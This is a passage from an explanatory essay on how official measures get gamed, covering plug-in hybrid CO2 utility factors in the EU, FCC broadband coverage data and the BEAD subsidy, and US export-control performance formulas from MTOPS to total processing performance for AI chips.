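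The gap also varies between makers. Over the three years it averaged 9 per cent for Toyota and 26 per cent for Renault and Fiat. Under the old test, Toyota had one of the largest gaps in the Dutch data. A uniform correction would therefore be unfair to Toyota, just as Volkswagen called the uniform American correction unfair. Europe now has the data to correct each maker's results separately, which the American agency did not have in the 1980s. EU law required the Commission to set out by 2026 how it could make such adjustments from 2030, and Díaz and colleagues think they could start in 2027.

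### Plug-in hybrids and the utility factor

A plug-in hybrid has an engine and a battery that the owner can charge from the mains. Its official figure therefore depends on an assumption about how often owners plug it in. The laboratory measures emissions with the battery charged and again with it empty, and combines the two with a *utility factor*, the share of distance that the car is assumed to cover mainly on its battery:

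official figure = factor × battery-mode emissions + (1 − factor) × engine-mode emissions

Suppose a hypothetical car emits 150 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre on petrol and nothing on electricity. The same car would have an official figure of 30 grams with a factor of 0.8 and 105 grams with a factor of 0.3.

Official figures assumed that plug-in hybrids registered from 2021 to 2023 would cover an average of 84 per cent of their distance on electricity. Navas Gohlke and Gimbert (2025) found from the meter data that they covered only 27 per cent on electricity alone. Their Transport & Environment report, *Smoke screen*, put the emissions of plug-in hybrids registered in 2021 at 3.5 times the official figure, as the Commission had also found, and those of 2023 cars at 4.9 times. Adjusting for each model's sales reduced the 2023 ratio to about four. Díaz and colleagues, who averaged the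 gap car by car, put real emissions 265 per cent above the official figure for 2021 cars and 401 per cent above it for 2023 cars.

The ratio grew mainly because the official figure fell. Makers fitted larger batteries, and the average electric range rose by 25 per cent between 2021 and 2023. The formula assigns a higher factor to a car with a longer range, so official emissions fell by 26 per cent. Emissions on the road rose by 5 per cent.

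Even when drivers keep the battery charged, the engine in many plug-in hybrids starts during hard acceleration, on hills or at high speeds because the electric motor is too weak. Navas Gohlke and Gimbert calculated that the cars emitted 68 grams per kilometre in battery mode, while the test implied about 8. In *Towards zero CO2 emissions* (2025), European Commission researchers estimated that petrol plug-ins still emitted less on the road than petrol cars without a hybrid system, averaging 131 grams against 166.

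In 2023 the Commission decided to change the factor in two steps. The first applies to new models from 2025 and existing ones from 2026, and the second to new models from 2027 and existing ones from 2028. The next table shows the effect on a car with a 70-kilometre electric range. The last column gives Navas Gohlke and Gimbert's estimate for the plug-in hybrids in the 2023 data if each factor had applied to them.

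| Rule | Factor at 70 km | Official figure of the invented car | Real emissions ÷ official figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | just over 0.8 | about 30 g/km | nearly 4 |
| From 2025/26 | 0.54 | 69 g/km | nearly 2 |
| From 2027/28 | 0.34 | 99 g/km | 1.18 |

Carmakers lose a lot from this correction, because every plug-in hybrid they sell will count for less towards the fleet target. In 2025 the VDA called on the EU to reverse it. Navas Gohlke and Gimbert estimate that without the correction, carmakers could meet their targets with battery-electric cars at 45 per cent of sales instead of 58 per cent. Carmakers do not control whether customers plug the cars in, but they do choose the strength of the motor, and they gained from the old assumption for years.

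The dispute continued in 2026 over company cars. In December 2025 the Commission had proposed quotas for clean vehicles in company fleets, defining a "low-emission" car as one that emits no more than 50 grams per kilometre. A February 2026 position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, *Stellungnahme zum EU-KOM Vorschlag "Clean Corporate Vehicles" vom 16. Dezember 2025* (2026), rejected the quotas and objected to applying that limit while leaving the correction of the factor unchanged. The invented car would qualify at 30 grams but not at 69 or 99. In June, Díaz and colleagues instead recommended reviewing the factor regularly after the 2027 change so that it keeps up with how people use these cars.

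## Advertised broadband speed as the test of who is served

Governments wrote the official carbon dioxide test for European cars, although carmakers could get flattering results on it. For years, American broadband policy had no test. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecoms, asked internet providers where they offered service and at what advertised speed, and used their answers as its record of who could get broadband. Under EU law, makers of high-risk AI systems similarly declare their own accuracy.

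Providers advertise speed in megabits per second (Mbps), usually as a pair of numbers. A "25/3" plan offers up to 25 Mbps for downloads and 3 for uploads.

### One connected home in a block

The FCC introduced Form 477 in 2000 to collect data from broadband providers, and at first asked only about subscribers. According to *Red is Sus* (2024), a study of doubtful coverage claims, providers reported by postal code and, from 2008, by census tract. From 2013 the FCC also required each provider to list the census blocks where it offered service, with the maximum speed in each. A census block, the smallest area the Census Bureau uses, is often a single city block but can be very large in the countryside.

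The FCC required a provider to list every block where it "does, or could" connect a customer at an advertised speed without "an extraordinary commitment of resources". One such address was enough for the official statistics to treat every home in the block as served.

Suppose a rural block has 200 homes and a cable company has connected one of them with a 100/20 plan. The company correctly lists the block at 100/20, so all 200 homes officially count as covered. If a county had 40 fully connected blocks of this size and ten like this one, 8,010 of its 10,000 homes would have service, but official coverage would still be 100 per cent.

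Reporting the maximum speed caused a similar error. Internet service over a telephone line (DSL) gets slower with distance from the provider's equipment. A phone company might offer 25/3 to the nearest home in the block and 5/1 to the other 199, but it would report 25/3 for the whole block. The record would then show 200 homes with a choice of two broadband providers, even though both companies had reported truthfully.

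### What depended on the form

Section 706 of the Telecommunications Act of 1996 requires the FCC to decide every year whether advanced internet service is reaching all Americans "in a reasonable and timely fashion". If it is not, the FCC must act immediately to remove barriers to investment and promote competition. Brendan Carr, then a commissioner and now chairman, objected in 2024 that a negative finding could be used to justify more aggressive regulation, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Pleased With Pace of Broadband Deployments*.

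To make the finding, the FCC needs a threshold for advanced service. It chose 25/3 in 2015 and replaced it with 100/20 in its *2024 Section 706 Report*. Until that report, the agency relied mainly on Form 477 data to count the people below the threshold. Federal and state agencies also used the data to decide where to subsidize new networks. In the invented block, the 199 homes without cable would have looked served, so they would have had little chance of a subsidy.

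Nobody routinely checked the filings. A provider called BarrierFree served no census blocks in June 2017, but six months later it claimed to serve nearly 1.5 million, with download speeds of 940 Mbps and upload speeds of 880 Mbps. The trade site Telecompetitor reported that Free Press, a consumer advocacy group, found that the company seemed to have listed every block in eight states. BarrierFree told MediaPost that part of its submission had been "parsed incorrectly in the upload process".

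By then the FCC had publicised a draft report that put the number of Americans without 25/3 service at 19.4 million. The corrected number was 21.3 million. According to the Benton Institute's *Chairman Pai touted false broadband data despite clear signs it wasn’t accurate*, the false claims covered blocks with nearly 62 million people, yet correcting them raised the national total without service by only 1.9 million. Most of those people must have lived in blocks that another provider also listed. A false claim therefore did the most damage in places with no other provider, the places that needed subsidies.

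The FCC commissioner Geoffrey Starks complained that the chairman took nearly two months to circulate a corrected report, and that its conclusion stayed the same. The corrected share of the population without service was about 6.5 per cent, and the FCC still found progress adequate. In 2024, about 7 per cent of Americans lacked the faster 100/20 service, and the FCC, with different members, found progress inadequate. The 2024 majority also applied a stricter test, reading the law as requiring service for "all Americans", whereas the earlier reports had asked whether coverage was improving.

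### Advertised, available and measured speed

An advertised speed is what a provider says it sells in an area. An available speed is what a household can order at its address. A measured speed is what the household's devices receive, which also depends on its plan, its Wi-Fi and how many neighbours are online. Estimates of how many Americans the FCC had missed differ widely because some count available speeds and others measured ones.

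In 2020, the commercial comparison site BroadbandNow entered 11,663 random addresses that FCC data showed as served into the address checkers on nine large providers' websites. *FCC Reports Broadband Unavailable to 21.3 Million Americans* estimated from the results that 42 million people had no access to wired broadband or fixed wireless, which connects a home by radio from a nearby mast. The estimate assumes that the nine companies are typical of the rest, and address checkers make mistakes, but a company has little reason to turn away a customer it could connect.

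Microsoft instead estimated actual speeds from data it collects while maintaining its software. Microsoft's *It's time for a new approach for mapping broadband data* (2019) reported that 162.8 million people did not use the internet at broadband speeds, while the FCC said that 25 million lacked access. Daily Yonder (2019) noted that 162.8 million was about half the population. But the figure includes families that buy a slow plan because it is cheaper, even if fibre runs past their door, so it is a poor measure of how many people could not get broadband.

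Microsoft's data is more persuasive for individual places. In Ferry County, Washington, the FCC reported 100 per cent coverage, but Microsoft found 2 per cent of people using broadband. Local officials told the company that very few residents could get broadband, so cheap plans were probably not the main reason for the gap.

In the FCC's measurement programme, cable and fibre services generally delivered the speeds their providers advertised, according to the Benton Institute's *The effect of "maximum advertised speed" on coverage numbers*. DSL can deliver as little as 72 per cent of its advertised speed, which would give a 25 Mbps plan 18 Mbps, well under the old threshold. The programme had a small sample and no category for fixed wireless, which hills and leaves can obstruct.

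### The case for the old form

Providers could defend the form as cheap to complete, because a company needed only a list of blocks and nobody had to know where each house stood. They could also say that the FCC had not designed it for handing out subsidies. *Red is Sus* traces the form to a need to understand availability and competition across the country, and a rough national picture was good enough for that.

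The form's errors also mostly overstated coverage. If no provider listed a block, the homes there almost certainly had no service, so a subsidy would not pay for a second network. The FCC defended block reports on similar grounds in 2020, calling them "imperfect" but valuable for finding the least-served parts of the country. This argument holds for deciding where to spend first, but not once most blocks without a listed provider have received money, because the remaining unserved homes are then in blocks reported as served. The FCC had itself conceded that the data were not sufficient to show where support should go.

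By then the large providers were helping to replace the form. Their trade association, USTelecom, piloted an address-level list and called it workable and cost effective in *Mapping the Broadband Gap*. Congress approved $98 million to build a national list.

### The address-level map

The Broadband DATA Act of March 2020 required the FCC to collect data for each location instead of each block. The FCC now keeps a list, called the Fabric, of the homes and businesses where a provider could install broadband. Twice a year, providers report which of these locations they can serve and at what maximum advertised speed. They may claim a location they don't yet serve only if they could connect it within ten business days, without charging for an extension of their network. State and local governments, tribes and residents can challenge a claim, and the FCC must carry out audits.

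If the cable in the hypothetical block runs past 30 of the 200 homes, the company can now claim to serve only those 30. The other 170 appear on the map as unserved and can attract a subsidy.

BroadbandNow repeated its checks on the new map, testing more than 1,000 addresses in each state except Alaska and Hawaii. It found that 22.1 per cent of providers' claims failed, with the highest failure rates for DSL (53 per cent) and fixed wireless (58 per cent). But only 1.27 per cent of addresses had no service, compared with 13 per cent in 2020. Most addresses are covered by several claims, and a household has no service only if all of them are false.

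| Estimate | People without service | FCC figure used for comparison | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2019 | 162.8 million | 25 million | Observed speeds |
| BroadbandNow, 2020 | 42 million | 21.3 million | Address checks |
| BroadbandNow, 25/3 on the new map | 22 million | about 21 million | Address checks |
| BroadbandNow, 100/20 in 2025 | 26.0 million | 19.6 million | Address checks |

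The last row comes from an audit of 109,473 addresses, according to Telecompetitor. The FCC's later figures imply that fewer than 14 million people lacked 100/20 service by June 2024, so BroadbandNow may have compared its audit with an older official total.

Claims about individual addresses can still be false. Companies in an earlier subsidy programme, the Connect America Fund, certified to regulators which addresses they served. Manda, Srinivasavaradhan, Koduru and colleagues (2024), in *The Efficacy of the Connect America Fund in Addressing US Internet Access Inequities*, looked up a representative sample of 537,000 of these addresses on the companies' own websites. Service of any kind was available at only 55 per cent of them, and service that met the programme's requirements at 33 per cent, according to *Enabling Data-Driven Policymaking Using Broadband-Plan Querying Tool (BQT+)* (2025).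 The companies had taken public money to serve these addresses, so they too had a reason to overstate their coverage.

The map, too, still records advertised speed, and a large subsidy now depends on it. In 2021 Congress created the $42.45 billion Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) programme. About $37 billion of this went to states according to their number of unserved locations, meaning those where no provider claimed at least 25/3 over a wire or licensed radio frequencies. The Benton Institute counted 2,043,676 locations that fell outside this category only because a DSL or fixed wireless company claimed exactly 25/3.

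Some of these claims changed quickly. In North Carolina, the mobile company UScellular claimed exactly that speed at 1.13 million locations on one edition of the map and at 224,000 on the next, according to *Our Fixation on 25/3 Mbps*, a post on the broadband industry blog POTs and PANs. T-Mobile's claims fell only from 1.06 million to 1.04 million. Challenging a speed is harder than challenging availability because the FCC does not accept an ordinary speed test as proof. The refusal is reasonable, since a test on a phone may measure poor Wi-Fi instead of the provider's line, but it leaves residents with no obvious way to disprove an advertised speed.

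### Disputes in 2025 and 2026

Nobody knows how accurate the new map is. In *Broadband*, his testimony to a House subcommittee, Andrew Von Ah (2026) of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the congressional auditor, said that "a nontrivial amount of inaccurate data" reaches the map. The GAO asked the FCC in 2025 to evaluate its checks on the data, and the FCC had not finished by July 2026. In June 2025, the FCC relaxed one safeguard by letting a "qualified engineer" certify a provider's data instead of a licensed professional engineer, whom small companies had struggled to find.

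Corrections also depend on who has the time to ask for them. *Are We Up to the Challenge?* (Marques and Marwell, 2024) found that in the early challenges, people in Nebraska contested more than three-quarters of the state's locations, and that about 58 per cent of all challenges concerned fixed wireless. Some of the programme participants and other stakeholders interviewed for GAO's *Broadband Deployment* (2026) called the process burdensome and unclear. For example, smaller communities and providers with limited resources can find it difficult to challenge many locations at once. False claims may therefore stay on the map longer in places with few staff. Providers also complain about how much proof they must supply to restore a claim that the FCC has removed. *Industry Wants More Changes to FCC’s Broadband Data Collection* (Casper, 2026) reports that the FCC opened that question in May 2026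 and that trade groups were sharply divided over it by August.

Satellite companies report service at over 99.7 per cent of locations. The FCC's *Sixth Report and Order and Fifth Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) declined to require extra evidence from them, noting that obstacles such as trees vary from one house to the next. *Statement of Commissioner Anna Gomez* (2026) called the satellite figure misleading. A satellite can reach almost any single home, but it lacks the capacity to give every home in a populated area 100/20 Mbps at once. Fewer than half of satellite users got that speed in 2025. The share of Americans with three or more providers offering 100/20 Mbps is 77 per cent counting satellite and 43.4 per cent without it.

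Those two percentages come from the FCC's annual finding of August 2026, which again judged deployment reasonable and timely. The FCC (2026) reported that 96.9 per cent of Americans could get 100/20 service without a satellite. *The 2026 FCC Broadband Report* (POTs and PANs, 2026) questioned this figure and suggested that some providers were reporting exactly 100/20 while delivering less. The post gave no measurements, but the suspicion is plausible because earlier claims had clustered at exactly 25/3.

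The map still determines who gets money. *States Receive BEAD Cleanup Round Locations* (Neenan, 2026) reported that in November 2026 states received lists of locations tentatively eligible for a new BEAD round. The states have about three months to hear and settle challenges.

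## Peak computing speed in export law, from supercomputers to AI chips

Export officials wanted a number that anyone could work out from a computer's design, whereas American broadband officials relied on the speeds that providers chose to report. Since 1991, exporters have needed a US licence to ship computers, and later AI chips, above a set theoretical speed to countries such as China and Russia. Officials have used three formulas for this speed and have repeatedly raised or redrawn the limit.

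All three formulas start from the *peak rate*, the highest number of operations per second that a chip could perform in theory. It equals the number of operations the chip can finish in one clock tick multiplied by the number of ticks per second. According to Netlib, an online library of mathematical software, manufacturers usually quote this rate when they describe a computer. Netlib's *Theoretical Peak Performance* calls this limit "the computational speed of light of the system". Real programs run slower, often much slower, because the chip has to wait for data.

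### The MTOPS formula

The US Commerce Department began using MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, in 1991. European exporters used the same formula, which *Council Regulation (EC) No 1334/2000* (2000) sets out in full.

An exporter first divided the computer into "computing elements", the separate parts that do arithmetic. For each element the exporter worked out a rate, R, the number of additions or multiplications it could finish in a microsecond, using the shortest time that the manufacturer certified. The next step adjusted R for the number of bits in each operation:

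theoretical performance (TP) = R × (1/3 + bits ÷ 96)

An operation on 64-bit numbers therefore counted in full, one on 32-bit numbers counted as two-thirds and one on 16-bit numbers as half. Finally the exporter added the elements together, starting with the fastest:

MTOPS = TP₁ + 0.75 × (TP₂ + TP₃ + …)

The factor of 0.75 applied to computing elements that shared a memory. For elements with separate memories, the factor fell in steps as machines grew, reaching 0.3 in the largest, and it was lower still if the links between elements were slow.

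A hypothetical processor runs at 500 megahertz and finishes one 64-bit addition and one 64-bit multiplication per clock cycle. The formula treats it as two elements of 500 each, so its rating is 500 + 375 = 875 MTOPS. Four of these processors sharing a memory have eight elements and a rating of 500 + 7 × 375 = 3,125. Doubling the clock speed doubles both ratings. If the memory can supply numbers for only a quarter of the operations, a program runs at a quarter of the speed, but the rating stays the same.

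*Export Controls* (2000), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), found that MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) depended heavily, "if not exclusively", on a chip's clock rate. The report noted that MTOPS ignored the time a chip takes to fetch data and the speed of the connections inside the machine. In December 1997, a meeting of officials, company representatives and academics had found that delivered performance could vary by a factor of two relative to the rating. The participants still considered MTOPS good enough for a single computing element, but wanted officials to review any such measure every two years.

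The formula also gave legal weight to advertising. If a manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure that parts of its computer worked at the same time, the exporter had to assume that they did. A marketing claim could therefore raise the computer's rating closer to the limit.

### Limits that followed the market

From 1996, American rules sorted countries into four tiers. Exporters could send computers to Western Europe and Japan without a licence, but could send almost no powerful ones to Iran or Libya. Most of the argument was about the third tier of around 50 countries, which included China, Russia, India and Israel. The table combines figures from *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) and GAO. Its figures from 1996 onwards are the limits for the third tier.

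| Announced or introduced | Licence needed above (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 2,000 for military users, 7,000 for civilians |
| July 1999 | 6,500 for military users, 12,300 for civilians |
| February 2000 | 20,000 for civilians |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for everyone |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

In the autumn of 1999, Apple used the limit to advertise its new Power Mac G4. In a television commercial, tanks surrounded the computer while an announcer said that the US government had classified it as a weapon and that computers with Intel's Pentium chip were harmless. The G4 chip could perform four additions and four multiplications on 32-bit numbers per clock cycle. At 450 megahertz, the formula gives 1,200 + 900 = 2,100 MTOPS for that part of the chip alone.

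Apple's computer was rated at just over 2,000, and a 1997 act of Congress still restricted exports above 2,000 that autumn. Exporters had to notify the Commerce Department before sending such a computer to a third-tier country, and needed a licence if an agency objected within ten days. President Clinton had told Congress in July that the notification level would rise to 6,500, but the act imposed a six-month wait. The "weapon" was therefore an ordinary desktop computer that needed some extra paperwork for about 50 countries until early 2000, and most of Apple's customers were elsewhere. Apple used a legal number to sell its product, as Austin had done with its tax ratings.

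The administration chose the later limits by asking what the industry expected to sell. In August 2000 the fastest mass-market chip was rated between 3,000 and 4,000. Companies expected a chip rated at 6,100 that autumn and widely available eight-chip computers rated at 26,000 in early 2001. The administration set the limit at 28,000. The 1997 act also required the President to report to Congress all military uses of the computers that would no longer need licenses. According to GAO, the President's report covered 22 of the 172 known uses that ran on machines up to the new limit.

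The forecast behind the 2002 increase was less accurate. An industry coalition had asked for a higher limit, and its representatives told defence officials that large numbers of servers with 32 of Intel's Itanium chips would reach the market early that year. Such a server performed at nearly 190,000 MTOPS. The President's report named ten companies that would make them. GAO contacted all ten for *Export Controls* (2002) and found that only Unisys was making them in May. Some of the others planned to start in 2003 or later, and some had no plans to make them.

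Commerce officials had not studied what foreign companies were selling themselves because, they said, the industry had made its case informally. Demand for such machines was not very large either. In 2001 the department received 16 licence applications for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS and approved 15, including six for sales to China. Commerce replied that it had reviewed the matter thoroughly. The State Department conceded the report had shortcomings but said its main point still held, because buyers could get the same power by linking smaller computers.

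By then the limit had risen almost a thousandfold since 1993. Officials had to raise it, because a limit left at 2,000 would soon have covered most of the world's office computers. New desktops in 2004 had ratings between 6,000 and 12,000. But a limit that rises with the market mainly controls how soon a buyer can get a fast computer, and nobody had worked out how much that delay benefited the United States.

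### Clusters of unlicensed computers

The State Department's point about linked computers was serious because by 1999 people were building "clusters", groups of ordinary computers that divide a problem between them, with a combined performance of about 70,000 MTOPS. Every part could be bought without a licence. The rules did not add up the performance of computers joined by an ordinary local network, so a hundred linked machines had the same legal rating as one.

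The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, estimated that linking computers into a cluster added only 10 to 30 per cent to their cost. Its analysts wrote in 2000 that ignoring clusters led to "a false sense of security". GAO printed a photograph of a cluster at a research centre in India, a third-tier country, and concluded that the controls were ineffective.

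Clusters had weaknesses, however. They reached at most a third of the performance of the best purpose-built machines, and some problems do not divide into parts that separate computers can work on. Officials at another weapons laboratory, Los Alamos, said a cluster was harder to operate than to build, because staff had to do by hand much of what a manufacturer's software would have done. In October 2001 the Defense Department concluded that a cluster could not match a single high-performance computer.

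GAO relied on that weakness of clusters when it criticised the higher limit in 2002, arguing that China would no longer have to make do with them. Two years earlier, it had cited clusters as evidence that the limit did not work. The two positions are compatible if the licence limit made computing less convenient and more expensive for a foreign weapons laboratory, but not impossible. Neither report estimated the extra cost.

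### Weighted teraflops

GAO and Commerce's technical advisers considered several replacements for MTOPS. Officials could have counted processors, but the industry did not agree on what a processor was. They could have used Linpack, a standard test in which a computer solves a large set of equations, but the result depends on the operating system. Some company representatives also warned that designers would find ways round any test officials chose.

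In April 2006 the Commerce Department's export office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, kept peak rate as its measure but changed how it was calculated. Its *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that cheap chips had gained circuits for sound and video that performed many operations on short numbers at once. Counting these operations overstated the scientific power of ordinary computers by as much as a factor of two. The old measure, MTOPS, also arguably understated "vector" supercomputers, which are specialised to process long lists of numbers and usually get much closer to their peak rate.

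The new measure, adjusted peak performance, counted only operations on numbers of 64 bits or more:

weighted teraflops = weight × 64-bit operations per tick × ticks per second ÷ 1 trillion

The exporter multiplied each processor's peak speed by 0.9 if it was a vector processor and by 0.3 if it was not, then added up the results. The bureau called 0.3 a rough approximation of how other machines performed relative to vector ones over a range of applications. In effect, the formula included an average real-world gap, much as the American fuel label did with its flat cuts from 1985. Exporters needed a licence above 0.75 weighted teraflops.

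The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) gives example calculations for several machines. An ordinary server processor of the time ran at 2.6 gigahertz and finished two 64-bit operations per clock cycle, so its rating was 0.3 × 2 × 2.6 ÷ 1,000 = 0.00156.

| Computer | Processors that count | Weighted teraflops |
|---|---|---|
| Four-processor servers linked by Ethernet, any number | 4 | 0.006 |
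| Cray XT3, with ordinary processors on Cray's own network | 1,024 | 1.6 |
| Cray X1E, with vector processors | 1,024 | 16.6 |

About 481 ordinary processors on Cray's network would have crossed the limit, as would 47 vector processors. No number of the same ordinary processors on an Ethernet network would have crossed it. The bureau openly accepted this. It set the limit where it did partly because Chinese clusters were already on the public list of the world's 500 fastest computers, and it concentrated on specialised machines that it thought it could still control.

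The GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found, as GAO had found before, that the President's report to Congress did not fully address what the law required. The countries that coordinate these controls agreed in December 2009 to raise the new limit, and the Bureau of Industry and Security changed the American rules after a report to Congress in February 2011.

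The 2006 formula gave a chip that could not handle 64-bit numbers a rating of zero. That did little harm when the worry was nuclear simulation, which needs precise arithmetic. But developers found that AI models work well even when their weights, the numbers that make up the model, are only 16 or 8 bits long. AI chips therefore do most of their work in the short operations that the bureau had stopped counting.

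### Total processing performance

In October 2022 the bureau began to control AI chips by a rating that gave credit for short operations, and a year later it named the rating total processing performance (TPP). The formula is:

TPP = 2 × multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions × bits per operation

A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Data sheets count this as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. If a data sheet gives the rate in trillions of operations per second, the exporter only has to multiply it by the number of bits to get TPP, so a rate stated at 16 bits is multiplied by 16.

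Nvidia's H200 has a peak of about 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, and multiplying by 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800. AMD's MI325X has a peak of about 1,300 trillion, which gives 20,800. If a chip runs twice as fast on numbers half as long, its TPP is the same at either length, so the maker gains nothing by quoting a different one. A 16-bit operation counts for a quarter as much as a 64-bit one under TPP, compared with half as much under MTOPS.

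Nvidia advertises a speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second for the H200 at 16 bits. This figure applies when half the numbers in a calculation are zeros, which the chip can skip. The export rules count only the speed without skipping, which is half as high.

### Chips that Nvidia designed to fit the rules

Under the October 2022 limit, a chip needed a licence for China if its rating was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip for training AI models, had a rating of 4,992 and a link speed of exactly 600. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same rating but a link speed of 400. It also offered them the H800, a version of the much faster H100. The H800 could keep the H100's full rating of about 15,800, more than three times the 4,800 threshold, because its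 links were slower than 600 gigabytes per second.

In October 2023 the US Bureau of Industry and Security dropped link speed from its test, so sellers could no longer avoid the licence requirement by slowing a chip's links. Any chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more needed a licence. To stop buyers from using many smaller chips instead, the bureau added *performance density*, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A data-centre chip needed a licence or prior notice to the government at a TPP of 2,400 if its density was at least 1.6, or at a TPP of 1,600 if its density was at least 3.2.

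Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368, just below the first line, and a density of about 2.9, just below the second. Nvidia also made a slightly slower version of its most powerful gaming card for China, cutting the TPP from nearly 5,300 to about 4,700 because the density test did not apply to gaming cards below 4,800.

Carmakers had often improved their results on the European carbon dioxide test without improving the car. Nvidia did change its chips, making the H800 exchange data more slowly and the H20 perform less arithmetic. The rule's weakness was that Nvidia could choose which part to slow down, so it slowed the part the formula measured and left the rest as fast as possible.

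### Memory bandwidth and the January 2026 rule

The H20 had higher *memory bandwidth*, the rate at which a chip reads data from its memory, than the H100. Neither TPP nor density measured this. The H20's bandwidth was about 4,000 gigabytes per second and the H100's was 3,350, although the H100's TPP was almost seven times as high.

Bandwidth matters most when people use a finished AI model. A language model writes its answer in fragments of words, and the chip has to read essentially all the model's weights for each fragment. If a model has 70 billion one-byte weights, or 70 gigabytes, the H20 can read them at most 57 times a second for a single user and the H100 at most 48. The H20 can then produce text faster, although it is the weaker chip. The H100 is faster when answering many users at once, because a chip reads the weights once for all of them and arithmetic becomes the bottleneck.

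In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, citing the speed of the chip's memory and links. Officials let sales resume within a few months. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the rules much further. Since 15 January 2026, the bureau has considered exports to China case by case, instead of presuming that it will refuse them, if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

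The bureau gave the H200 and the MI325X as examples. The MI325X's TPP of 20,800 is 99 per cent of the limit, so officials appear to have set the limit to fit products already on sale, as they had in 2000. The H200 has more than six times the TPP of the H20, so the change also shows that policy alone can move a limit a long way.

Other conditions make it harder to design a chip for the limit:

- The chip must already have been on sale in the United States when the rule appeared.
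- Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to American customers.
- The exporter must explain any change in the chip's specifications since its launch.
- An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment and confirm the TPP, bandwidth and other figures.

Under the first two conditions, a chip made only for China, such as the H20, would not qualify for the easier review. The laboratory test is also new. For three decades officials had mostly relied on exporters' calculations from manufacturers' data, whereas Nebraska had insisted in 1920 on testing tractors itself. The bureau expected the change to add about 100 licence applications a year.

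### Counting a whole data centre

A Chinese company can use chips without importing them by renting them over the internet in another country. On 19 November 2026 the bureau extended its licensing rules to address this. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, an exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

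"Significant" means a total TPP of more than 12,000,000, roughly the combined rating of 758 H200s, 577 MI325Xs or 5,070 H20s. The threshold applies to a single data centre or to a group of "linked" ones, meaning networked sites that share resources, balance work between them and copy data as a unified whole.

This reverses the old treatment of clusters. Under the 2006 formula, whether processors counted together depended on the kind of network connecting them, and computers on an ordinary network were counted separately. Officials now add up the TPP of all the chips in one building, and sometimes several buildings, however the chips are connected. The total still overstates what the chips can do together, because they lose time exchanging data, but a buyer can no longer avoid the limit by choosing smaller chips or cheaper cables.

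A buyer could still rent 700 H200s at each of several unconnected sites. Splitting the chips this way would significantly hinder training one large model, because the chips must constantly exchange data, but would hardly affect answering users' questions. Morrison Foerster advised companies with several sites to consider whether the rule might count them together, and whether to keep customers from the listed countries separate. The firm expects the industry's comments, due by 19 January 2027, to focus on the threshold and the method of adding sites together. Data centres that already serve customers from the listed countries above the threshold have 90 days from the start of the rule to obtain a licence.

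In the same rule, the bureau extended its licence requirements to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk that buyers there would pass chips on. It also formally withdrew most of a January 2025 framework that would have divided the world into tiers again, this time for AI chips.

### For and against a limit on peak speed

The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2006 guide lists four requirements for a rating used in export control: it must be easy to calculate, independent of software, open to government audit and expressed as one number. A peak rate meets all four. An exporter can usually calculate it from published data, and an official can check the result without running a program or seeing a foreign customer's software. Programming cannot raise a chip's speed above its peak. A maker would also find it hard to understate the rate to avoid export controls without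 telling its other customers that the chip is slower than it is.

The main argument against such limits is that they are a poor guide to danger. The F-22 fighter was designed on a Cray rated at 958 MTOPS, about a quarter of the speed that common multi-processor chips later reached. In 2002 computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS met 98 per cent of the US Defense Department's needs. A licence limit high enough to exempt office computers would not have kept a foreign air force from doing the same work.

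Some evidence suggests that foreign weapons designers wanted the controlled machines. Russia evaded the licence rules to obtain 16 IBM computers and installed them at Arzamas-16, the laboratory where the Soviet Union had designed its hydrogen bomb. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that Russia moved them to a civilian centre in 1999, after two years of negotiation. A Sun computer turned up at a Chinese military research institute and was returned to the United States. In 2001 the US nuclear weapons agency judged that machines with an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS or more would significantly help Chinese designers.

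But evidence of demand does not show how much the limits slowed anyone. The lead researcher on the main study behind the policy had asked American agencies which countries could use such computers for which weapons, and received few answers. GAO complained repeatedly that the Defense Department had never assessed the question. Enforcement was also weak, with more than 700 checks on computers exported to China outstanding in January 2002.

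The evidence on AI chips is newer and mixed. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model, which performed close to the best American models of the time, on 2,048 H800s. Nvidia had designed the H800 to comply with the 2022 rules, so the first limit did not keep Chinese developers from building a strong model. But DeepSeek's engineers had to write special software to work around the slow links between chips, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said earlier that year that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

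Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls a failure in May 2025 and said they had cut the company's share of the Chinese market from 95 per cent to 50 by encouraging Chinese rivals. Huang had an obvious interest in lifting the controls, but a limit loses force over time if foreign buyers can develop their own chips. People work hard to get round the limits through special versions of chips, resale and rental, which is more convincing evidence that the limits matter. It shows that access to American chips is valuable, but not how much progress the lack of access prevents.

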